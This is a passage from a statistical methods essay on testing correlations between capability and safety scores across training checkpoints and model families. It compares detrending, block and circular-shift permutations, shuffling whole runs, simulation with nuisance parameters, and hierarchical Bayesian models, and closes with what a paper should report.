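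$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}$$

*Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* describes this correction as one of the earliest. It divides the number of checkpoints by $(1+ab)/(1-ab)$. If $b$ is zero, the number doesn't change, which is consistent with the rule that only one list needs to be exchangeable. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5, 30 checkpoints count as 18 independent ones. If both are 0.9, the factor is 1.81/0.19, or about 9.5, and 30 checkpoints count as only about three.

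That last figure is too pessimistic, because the formula is a large-sample approximation. It implies that the correlation varies more than it does between random walks, which are more strongly dependent. A direct calculation for 30 normally distributed points gives a standard deviation of about 0.39, which is what seven or eight independent points would give. Plain shuffling would still reject the null hypothesis roughly 40% of the time when the scores are unrelated.

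In practice, the group would also have to estimate $a$ and $b$ from the same few checkpoints, and a short, strongly dependent series gives poor estimates. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* describes a test that estimates the variance of the correlation from the data. This estimate can be negative, which is impossible for a variance. The test then substitutes $1/n$, the value for independent points, so it no longer corrects for dependence.

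### Removing the trend from a real example

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) correlated social bias with language ability across checkpoints. Their bias score is the share of sentence pairs in which a model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart. Their ability score comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. They list both scores for the open model OLMo 2 1B at the start of training and every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000. The correlation across these 37 checkpoints is 0.91.

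The study treats each checkpoint as an observation and does not remove the trend over training. In the main training run, the correlation between bias and language ability was 0.96 over the first ten checkpoints and 0.90 over all 40. The study takes this as a sign that the two are more closely associated early in training. But both scores rise fastest early on, and two unrelated scores that did the same could show this pattern.

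Their published scores are enough to try two common repairs. We can fit a trend to each score and correlate what is left over, or correlate the changes from each checkpoint to the next. The table shows the results alongside those of *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?*, which correlated the gap between training and validation accuracy with a measure of how differently individual training examples affect a model's parameters. That paper applied both repairs within each of 90 fine-tuning runs and averaged the correlations.

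| What is correlated | Bias and ability, one run | Accuracy gap and gradient measure, average of 90 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Scores after removing a straight-line trend | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Scores after removing a logarithmic trend | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Changes over one interval | 0.29 | 0.59 |

Removing a trend works only if the fitted curve has the right shape. A straight line removes little of the trend in either study, because the scores rise quickly and then flatten. For bias and ability, a logarithmic curve removes almost all of the correlation, leaving 0.04. But it fits the first few checkpoints badly, and in different ways for the two scores, so 0.04 isn't trustworthy either. In the fine-tuning runs, a quadratic curve gives a correlation of 0.47, close to the logarithmic result.

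Fitting a flexible curve also leaves less information for the test. With ten checkpoints, removing a quadratic trend raises the correlation needed for significance from 0.63 to 0.71. With 30 checkpoints, it raises it only from 0.36 to 0.37. These thresholds assume that the residuals are independent, but residuals from neighbouring checkpoints are often still similar. A random walk has no fixed trend to remove, so fitting a line or curve won't make its values exchangeable.

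Correlating changes solves the random-walk problem because a random walk's changes are its independent steps. Plain shuffling is then valid, as the last column of Zhu and Xie's results shows. Shuffling would not be valid if the typical size of the changes followed a common schedule. For example, if two scores both improve quickly at first and slowly later, their changes can correlate for that reason alone.

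The 36 changes in bias and ability have a correlation of 0.29, below the 0.33 needed for significance. Without the first ten changes, when both scores rose fastest, the correlation is 0.31 across the other 26, so the early slowdown doesn't explain it. The data are compatible with either no short-term relation or a moderate one. This is much weaker evidence of a relation than the correlation of 0.91 across 37 points suggests.

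Changes are noisier than scores. Suppose the true change between checkpoints has a standard deviation of one percentage point on each benchmark, and each score has an independent error of the same size. A change contains the errors of two scores, so only a third of its variance comes from the true change. A true correlation of 0.7 between changes would appear as about 0.23, and a test on 29 changes would detect it less than a quarter of the time. The group could measure changes over three checkpoints instead of one to make the true changes larger, but 30 checkpoints provide only nine such changes that don't overlap.

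Correlating changes also does not test the original levels unless a model connects the two, as Zhu and Xie point out. For example, if safety improves several checkpoints after capability does, the changes at each checkpoint might be uncorrelated even though gains in capability lead to gains in safety.

Yahia and colleagues get better evidence from a separate analysis that uses test sentences as its units instead of checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they tested whether the model was more biased on sentences whose stereotyped words occur together more often in its training data. This correlation was absent at the start of training and consistently significant from step 2,000 onwards. In this analysis, the checkpoints show when the correlation appears and don't have to count as independent evidence for it.

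Correlations across checkpoints are common in current work. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses Spearman's correlation to relate pretraining loss to performance on later tasks. Using ranks doesn't remove a shared trend, since any two steadily rising scores have a rank correlation of 1. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 40 checkpoints of each of five Chinese language models. They found that checkpoints whose predictions resemble simple word-sequence statistics are also better at predicting how long people look at each word in two of three eye-tracking datasets. But both properties change during training, so a shared trend could explain part of the relation.

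### Shuffling blocks and shifting the series

Restricted permutations can preserve some of the checkpoints' order. For example, a block permutation divides the run into blocks of consecutive checkpoints and shuffles the blocks without changing the order inside them. This requires a stationary series and blocks much longer than the span over which checkpoints depend on each other. It is still only approximate, because checkpoints that were far apart become neighbours where two blocks meet.

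Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARC*, tested block shuffling on a different task, locating a sudden change in a single series. They simulated series of 120 points with a correlation of 0.5 between successive values, and used shuffling to build sets of candidate locations that should contain the true one 90% of the time. With plain shuffling, the sets from five of the seven scoring rules contained the true location only 24% to 30% of the time. Shuffling blocks of ten raised this to between 84% and 86%, but made the sets about five to seven times as long.

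Peng and colleagues recommend blocks two to three times as long as the gap at which the correlation between points becomes negligible. If successive checkpoints have a correlation of 0.9, the correlation falls below 0.1 at a gap of 22 checkpoints. Each block would then need at least 44 checkpoints, more than the whole run of 30.

A circular shift moves one series along by some number of checkpoints and puts the values that fall off the end back at the beginning. It keeps almost all of the order in both series and changes only how they line up. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) describes this as a permutation test restricted to a smaller group of permutations. The shifts form a group, as the validity proof requires, but every shift must also be equally probable under the null hypothesis. *fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026) makes the same point and warns that trying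 every possible shift doesn't by itself make the test valid.

Circular shifts fail when there is a trend. If both scores rise at every checkpoint, the real alignment pairs them in rank order, lowest with lowest and highest with highest. No other order gives a higher correlation, so the real alignment always ranks first. With 30 checkpoints, the one-sided p-value is therefore 1/30, or 0.033, and the test rejects at the 0.05 level even if the scores are unrelated.

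Both methods also leave few arrangements in a short run:

| Checkpoints | Smallest one-sided p-value, blocks of five | Smallest one-sided p-value, blocks of ten | Smallest one-sided p-value, circular shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/10 |
| 20 | 1/24 | 1/2 | 1/20 |
| 30 | 1/720 | 1/6 | 1/30 |

Even these arrangements aren't all informative. If scores at successive checkpoints have a correlation of 0.9, scores five checkpoints apart still have a correlation of 0.59, so a small shift barely changes the alignment. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) found this problem in brain recordings and concluded that short recordings don't allow enough usable shifts.

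*A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) avoids joining the end of the series to its beginning. It compares a segment of one series with segments of the other, shifted by up to $N$ steps in each direction, and only the shifted series has to be stationary. The conservative version rejects independence at level $\alpha$ if the real alignment is among the top $\alpha(N+1)$. At the 0.05 level, $N$ must be at least 19, so the shifted series needs at least 38 more values than the segment, and a run of 30 checkpoints is too short. At the 0.10 level, $N$ could be 9, but the segment would then have only 12 checkpoints.

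The studentised test in *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* has since been extended to pairs of series. Its guarantee requires a stationary series in which the dependence between points fades as they get further apart in time, and for dependent data it holds only in large samples. A run of 10 to 30 checkpoints with rising scores is not stationary and is too small a sample.

### Using whole training runs

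Runs of one recipe with different seeds are exchangeable, even if the checkpoints within each run depend strongly on each other. The group can therefore reduce each run to one capability score and one safety score, such as those of the final checkpoint, and shuffle the safety scores among the runs without modelling that dependence. However, 30 checkpoints from one run then count as a single data point, so getting ten points requires ten training runs.

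A correlation calculated within each run can also serve as the summary, but two unrelated measures will correlate positively if both rise during the run. The raw correlations in *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* were all positive, which a shared rise could explain. The correlation was still positive in 79 of the 90 runs after removing a logarithmic trend, and in 85 when calculated on changes over one epoch (a full pass through the training data). This is better evidence, although the 90 runs are five runs each of only 18 combinations of model and task.

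Independent runs can follow almost the same path. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 checkpoints of language models. At each one, they correlated the probabilities the model gave to words with simple statistics, such as how common each word is. Models trained with different seeds changed in such similar ways that the confidence intervals were mostly too narrow to see on the plots. If two measures rise and level off on the same schedule in every run, even their changes could be positively correlated every time.

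The group can test for this by shuffling whole trajectories between runs. Suppose it trains six models from one recipe and saves 30 checkpoints of each at the same steps:

1. Correlate capability with safety across the checkpoints of each run, and average the six correlations.
2. Leave the capability trajectories where they are, and reassign the six safety trajectories among the runs, keeping the checkpoints of each in order.
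3. Recalculate the average for all 6! = 720 assignments, including the real one.
4. Find the share of assignments with an average at least as high as the real one.

If a shared schedule is the only reason for the correlation, capability in one run will correlate as strongly with safety in another run as with safety in the same run. The test can give a small p-value only if runs that depart from the usual capability trajectory also tend to depart from the usual safety trajectory in a matching way. It assumes that the runs are exchangeable but assumes nothing about trends or the dependence between checkpoints. Five runs allow a one-sided p-value as small as 1/120, but if the seeds produce nearly identical trajectories, there will be little variation to test.

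## Can simulation from an explicit model work where shuffling fails?

Shuffling whole trajectories requires several training runs, and shuffling within families requires families whose members are interchangeable. A researcher who has neither can use the classroom method and simulate unrelated scores from an explicit model. Aslanides and Savage modeled every student as independent, but simulated units can also belong to families, follow a size trend or resemble the unit before them.

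Biologists began simulating from an explicit model decades ago, because related species tend to resemble each other on many traits. *Phylogenetic Analyses of the Correlated Evolution of Continuous Characters* (Martins and Garland, 1991) simulated pairs of unrelated traits evolving along a family tree of species. Each trait changes at random along every branch, so two species share all the changes that happened before their lineages split. In these tests, the ordinary correlation across species virtually always gave too many false positives. Comparing that correlation with the simulated ones instead of a standard table corrected the false positive rate.

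The researcher has to specify the tree and how traits change along it, for example gradually or only when one species splits into two. Martins and Garland point out that every method for comparing species makes such assumptions, and that simulation requires the researcher to state them.

### Twelve models in four families

Suppose the invented group has 12 models from four families, with the same small, medium and large sizes in each family. After the group removes a linear effect of log size from both scores, the residuals correlate at 0.7. If the models were independent, the two-sided p-value would be about 0.016.

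The null model adds an average and a size effect to the earlier equations for families. For the model of size $i$ in family $f$, the capability score $X$ and safety score $Y$ are

$$X_{fi} = \mu_X + \beta_X z_i + A_f + U_{fi}, \qquad Y_{fi} = \mu_Y + \beta_Y z_i + B_f + V_{fi}$$

where $z_i$ is log size. As before, $A_f$ and $B_f$ belong to the whole family, and $U_{fi}$ and $V_{fi}$ to the individual model. The group has to estimate eight quantities, four for each score: the average $\mu$, the size slope $\beta$, the standard deviation of the family part and the standard deviation of the individual part. The test then works as follows:

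1. Fit the two equations separately, so that neither score helps to predict the other.
2. Draw four values of $A_f$, four of $B_f$, twelve of $U_{fi}$ and twelve of $V_{fi}$ from bell curves with the estimated standard deviations, all independently. Add the averages and size effects to get 12 simulated models.
3. Remove the effect of size from both simulated scores, as with the real ones, and calculate the correlation.
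4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 9,999 simulated datasets, and calculate the p-value with the $(b+1)/(m+1)$ rule.

The group could also use the plain correlation, without adjusting for size, because the simulated scores contain the size trends too. The chance correlations would then centre above zero if both scores rise with size.

Removing size has the advantage that most of the eight quantities stop mattering. A correlation ignores averages and overall scale, and step 3 takes out the slopes. Only one number per score is left, the share of the remaining variance that lies between families. If that share is the same for both scores, the simulation would give approximately these p-values for the correlation of 0.7:

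| Share of variance between families | p-value |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.016 |
| 20% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.04 |
| 80% | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.30 |

If the safety scores had no family component, the p-value would be 0.016 however large the family share was for capability, because shuffling is valid when at least one of the two lists of scores is exchangeable.

### Four families hardly determine the answer

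To estimate the share, the group compares how much the family averages differ with how much models differ inside a family. Let $M_W$ be the variance of the individual parts, estimated within families, and let $M_B$ be three times the variance of the four family averages. If families made no difference, $M_B$ and $M_W$ would be about equal. The usual estimate of the family part's variance is therefore

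$$\hat\sigma_A^2 = \frac{M_B - M_W}{3}$$

or zero if this is negative. If $M_B$ is four times $M_W$ for both scores, the estimated share is 50%, the simulation gives a p-value of 0.04, and the group has a significant result.

But with four families, an estimated share of 50% has a 95% confidence interval from 0% to about 95%. The p-value could be anything from 0.016 to about 0.25 across that interval. Running more simulations won't narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from having only four families.

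The estimate can be exactly zero even when families matter. In this design, if half the variance lay between families, the estimate would be zero about one time in seven. The simulation would then treat the models as independent and give the same p-value as if the group had ignored families. *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025) lists zero estimates among the known problems of fitting such models to very few groups. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* reports that, in an early version of one of its simulations, the fitted model estimated both variance components as zero even though the simulated questions were clustered.

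Checkpoints raise the same difficulty. The group could simulate a training run as a trend plus fluctuations that fade gradually, which would avoid cutting a short run into long blocks. It would then have to estimate the correlation between successive fluctuations, and short series give estimates that are too low. If the true correlation is 0.9, the average estimate from 30 checkpoints is about 0.78, and lower if the group also has to estimate the trend. Successive checkpoints would therefore be less correlated in the simulated runs than in the real one, and the p-value would tend to be too small.

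### Reporting the largest p-value

A nuisance parameter is an unknown quantity that affects the p-value but isn't being tested. *Monte Carlo tests with nuisance parameters* (Dufour, 2006) compares several ways to handle one. Simulating from a single estimate, as the group did with its 50%, is justified only in large samples. Aslanides and Savage did the same with their students' success rates, but a success rate can be estimated much more precisely from 63 students than a variance can from four families.

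Dufour's alternative repeats the simulation for every possible value of the nuisance parameter and reports the largest p-value. This is valid at any sample size because the range includes the true value, the p-value there is valid, and the maximum can't be smaller. The guarantee covers only the quantities varied across the simulations. If the assumed bell curves or common size slope are wrong, the largest p-value may be wrong too.

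The group would therefore run the simulation over a grid, for instance varying each score's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. The p-value is largest, at 0.30, when all the variance in both scores lies between families, so the result is no longer significant. In that case the 12 models carry only as much information as four family averages, and the correlation would have to reach 0.95 to be significant.

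Dufour acknowledges that taking the maximum p-value can be conservative, and a share of 100% is implausible if the models in a family visibly differ. The group can limit the search to a confidence interval for the shares if it adds the interval's error rate to the resulting p-value. This doesn't lower the p-value here because a 95% interval includes shares up to about 95%, where the p-value is about 0.25, and adding 0.05 brings it back to 0.30.

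A range is more informative than the maximum alone. The group could report that the p-value is below 0.05 if families account for up to half of the variance in both scores, and above 0.1 if they account for 80%. Readers who know the models can then judge which is more likely. The less favourable case seems realistic, because more than 80% of the variance in Holmström and colleagues' scores lay between the four larger families.

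### Estimating the family and model correlations separately

A Bayesian hierarchical model treats the shares as unknown instead of fixing them. The researcher gives every unknown quantity a prior, a probability distribution describing which values are plausible before seeing the data, and then uses the data to update it to a posterior distribution. The uncertainty about the correlation then includes the uncertainty about the shares. The model also allows one correlation between the family parts, $A_f$ and $B_f$, and another between the individual parts, $U_{fi}$ and $V_{fi}$. Both are zero under the simulation's null hypothesis.

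In *Computational Typology*, Jäger (2026) applies this approach to human languages, which also come in families. The data include 422 languages, classified by whether they mostly use prefixes or suffixes and whether they have prepositions or postpositions (which follow the noun). Among strongly suffixing languages, 21% have prepositions, compared with 92% of strongly prefixing ones. Jäger estimates a correlation of 0.79 when treating the languages as independent.

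The hierarchical model splits this into two estimates. Between families, the correlation is 0.71, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains it with 95% probability, given the model and priors) from 0.49 to 0.86. Between languages within a family, it is 0.50, but the interval runs from −0.67 to 0.98. Jäger's prior made every correlation from −1 to 1 equally probable, which corresponds to a 95% interval from −0.95 to 0.95, so the data added little information about the relation within families. Related languages mostly share these features, which leaves few differences from which to estimate the correlation.

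In a second example, languages within the same family differ enough to estimate a within-family correlation. Across 1,182 languages, those with more speakers tend to have more distinct speech sounds. Treating the languages as independent gives a correlation of 0.39, with an interval from 0.34 to 0.44. The hierarchical model gives 0.58 between families and −0.07 within them. Jäger concludes that a third factor, probably connected to geography and history, produced the family-level correlation. The results would not support this conclusion if the within-family interval were wide.

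The invented group would have too little data to estimate the correlation precisely at either level. Even if its four family averages correlated at 0.9, Fisher's transformation would give a 95% interval from about −0.45 to nearly 1. A within-family correlation of 0.6, after removing the effect of size, would have an interval from −0.18 to 0.92. A Bayesian model would give somewhat different intervals, depending on its priors, but it wouldn't add data from more families.

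With four families, the prior on the family standard deviation matters a lot. *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors* explains that one common choice, an inverse-gamma distribution with both parameters set to 0.01, favours variances close to zero, even though it looks uninformative. For the invented group, that would mean assuming the models are nearly independent. A uniform prior can instead produce implausibly large variances. According to *Generalized fiducial inference for normal linear mixed models* (2012), Andrew Gelman suggests a uniform prior on the standard deviation when there are at least five groups, and warns that with fewer than three it doesn't yield a proper posterior distribution.

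Gelman has also recommended the half-Cauchy prior, and *On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter* (2011) argues that it is a sensible default. For a standard deviation $\sigma$ and a scale $a$ that the researcher chooses, its density is

$$p(\sigma) = \frac{2}{\pi a\,(1+\sigma^2/a^2)}, \qquad \sigma \ge 0$$

Half of the probability lies below $a$, but about 6% lies above $10a$, so the estimate can still be large if the data support it. The group might set $a$ to five percentage points, then repeat the analysis with two and with ten. If the conclusion changes, it depends more on the prior than on the data from the 12 models.

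### Replacing family labels with a tree

Family labels don't distinguish close relatives from distant ones within a family. They make Spanish as closely related to Greek as to Portuguese, and would make a Llama model as close to a distant predecessor as to its own fine-tuned copy. Jäger therefore adds a family tree, inferred from word lists, and models both features as changing randomly along it while tending to return to a long-run average. In the prefix example, this narrows the language-level interval to 0.07 to 0.62, with an estimate of 0.35. The new estimate has a slightly different meaning, because it describes whether the two features tend to change together as languages evolve.

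Researchers have begun to build such trees for AI models. *LLM DNA* (2025) infers one from models' behaviour, without using release dates, and generally recovers the known history, such as the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3. Tieman and Markou applied another method, PhyloLM, to 30 of their models. PhyloLM treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a model's continuation as that model's variant of the gene. It counts two models as close relatives if they tend to continue the same prompts alike. Tieman and Markou found that PhyloLM and their own measure of how models write rank pairs of models differently, so the choice of method could change the null model.

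If a tree is based on behaviour, models may also look related partly because they refuse the same requests, and the tree then already contains some of the safety scores. Martins and Garland avoided this problem by assuming that their tree came from traits other than those under test. Recorded ancestry, such as which base model a developer fine-tuned, is safer where it exists. But no tree can represent a model that learned from another family's outputs, just as Jäger's tree can't represent words and habits that neighbouring languages borrow from each other.

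### Comparing the four methods

| Method | Null hypothesis | Main assumption | With few families | Scope of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling all models | The scores are independent across models | All models are exchangeable on at least one score | Too many false positives if both scores vary by family | Models in general, if the assumption holds |
| Shuffling within families | The scores are independent within each family | Members of a family are exchangeable on at least one score, so they have no shared size trend | Valid, but small families leave few arrangements | Differences within the tested families |
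| Simulation | The scores are unrelated apart from family and size effects | The equations are right, and so are the variances unless the researcher varies them | The p-value depends heavily on the assumed variances | Families and models that fit the equations |
| Hierarchical model | None needed; it estimates a correlation at each level | The equations and priors are reasonable | Wide intervals that depend on the priors | Families, and models within them, separately |

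For the 12 models, within-family shuffling has 6⁴ = 1,296 arrangements, enough for a small p-value, but the size trend rules it out. Simulation can account for both size and family, and it is the better choice if the group wants a p-value and will report how that p-value varies. A hierarchical model becomes more attractive as the number of families grows, but I would not expect it to give a conclusive result with four.

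Clustered standard errors are another common remedy, but they also need many clusters. Didenko and colleagues cite a guideline of about 50, and note that with 11 to 20 clusters, nominal 5% tests reject true null hypotheses 8% to 12% of the time. They also say that their 20 models are not a random sample. The invented group's four families aren't either, so any conclusion about other developers depends on the equations, not on how the group chose its models.

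### Giving only a scatter plot and an interval

With 12 models, the group could leave out the p-value and publish a labelled scatter plot with an interval for the correlation. The plot would show readers whether the correlation comes from one family, one outlier or the whole set. The interval would show that the data are compatible with both weak and strong correlations, which readers cannot tell from a p-value of 0.04 or 0.12.

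*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a statistics tool for small AI evaluations, favours this emphasis on estimates and intervals. It discusses whether people would ignore uncertainty even when given well-calibrated statistics, and describes reporting no uncertainty as far riskier.

Dependence between models affects the interval too. The interval for the correlation of 0.7 would run from 0.17 to 0.92 if the 12 models were independent, but from roughly −0.29 to 0.97 if 80% of the variance in both scores lay between model families. Publishing only the narrower interval would be as misleading as publishing only the p-value of 0.016.

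With four families, the plot and both intervals are still the better choice, because they don't encourage readers to draw a conclusion that the data can't support. If the group wants to describe only its own 12 models, it needs neither interval.

### What a paper should report

A reader can judge a p-value for a correlation across models only if the paper gives these facts:

- **The units.** The paper should say what each point is and how many there are, and give each model's family, size and base model. It should also explain why the researchers chose these models and whether they left any out.
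- **The search.** Readers need to know how many pairs of benchmarks, subsets of models and kinds of correlation the researchers tried, and which they chose before seeing the scores.
- **The shuffles.** "A permutation test with 10,000 shuffles" doesn't say what moved. The paper should state which scores could trade places, how many distinct arrangements that allows, whether the test is one-sided, and whether the p-value counts the real order.
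- **The null model.** For a simulation, the paper should give the equations, every estimated quantity and the range of p-values over plausible variances. It should say so if a variance estimate is zero.
- **The priors and settings.** For a Bayesian model, readers need the priors and the results under at least one alternative. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which tests whether AI evaluations can end early without changing their conclusions, also gives the number of random draws, the seed and the type of interval. Its intervals cover 94%, not the usual 95%, which a reader could not have guessed.
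- **The simpler result.** *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison* recommends reporting the naive test beside the corrected one. When it compared six models on 1,497 questions, accounting for the shared questions lowered the p-value from 0.013 to 0.0005, so corrections don't always weaken a result.

The paper should also publish both scores for every model, which for 12 models is a table of 24 numbers. A reader who doubts the null model can then try another. For example, Holmström and colleagues' published scores made it possible to control for family and size together.
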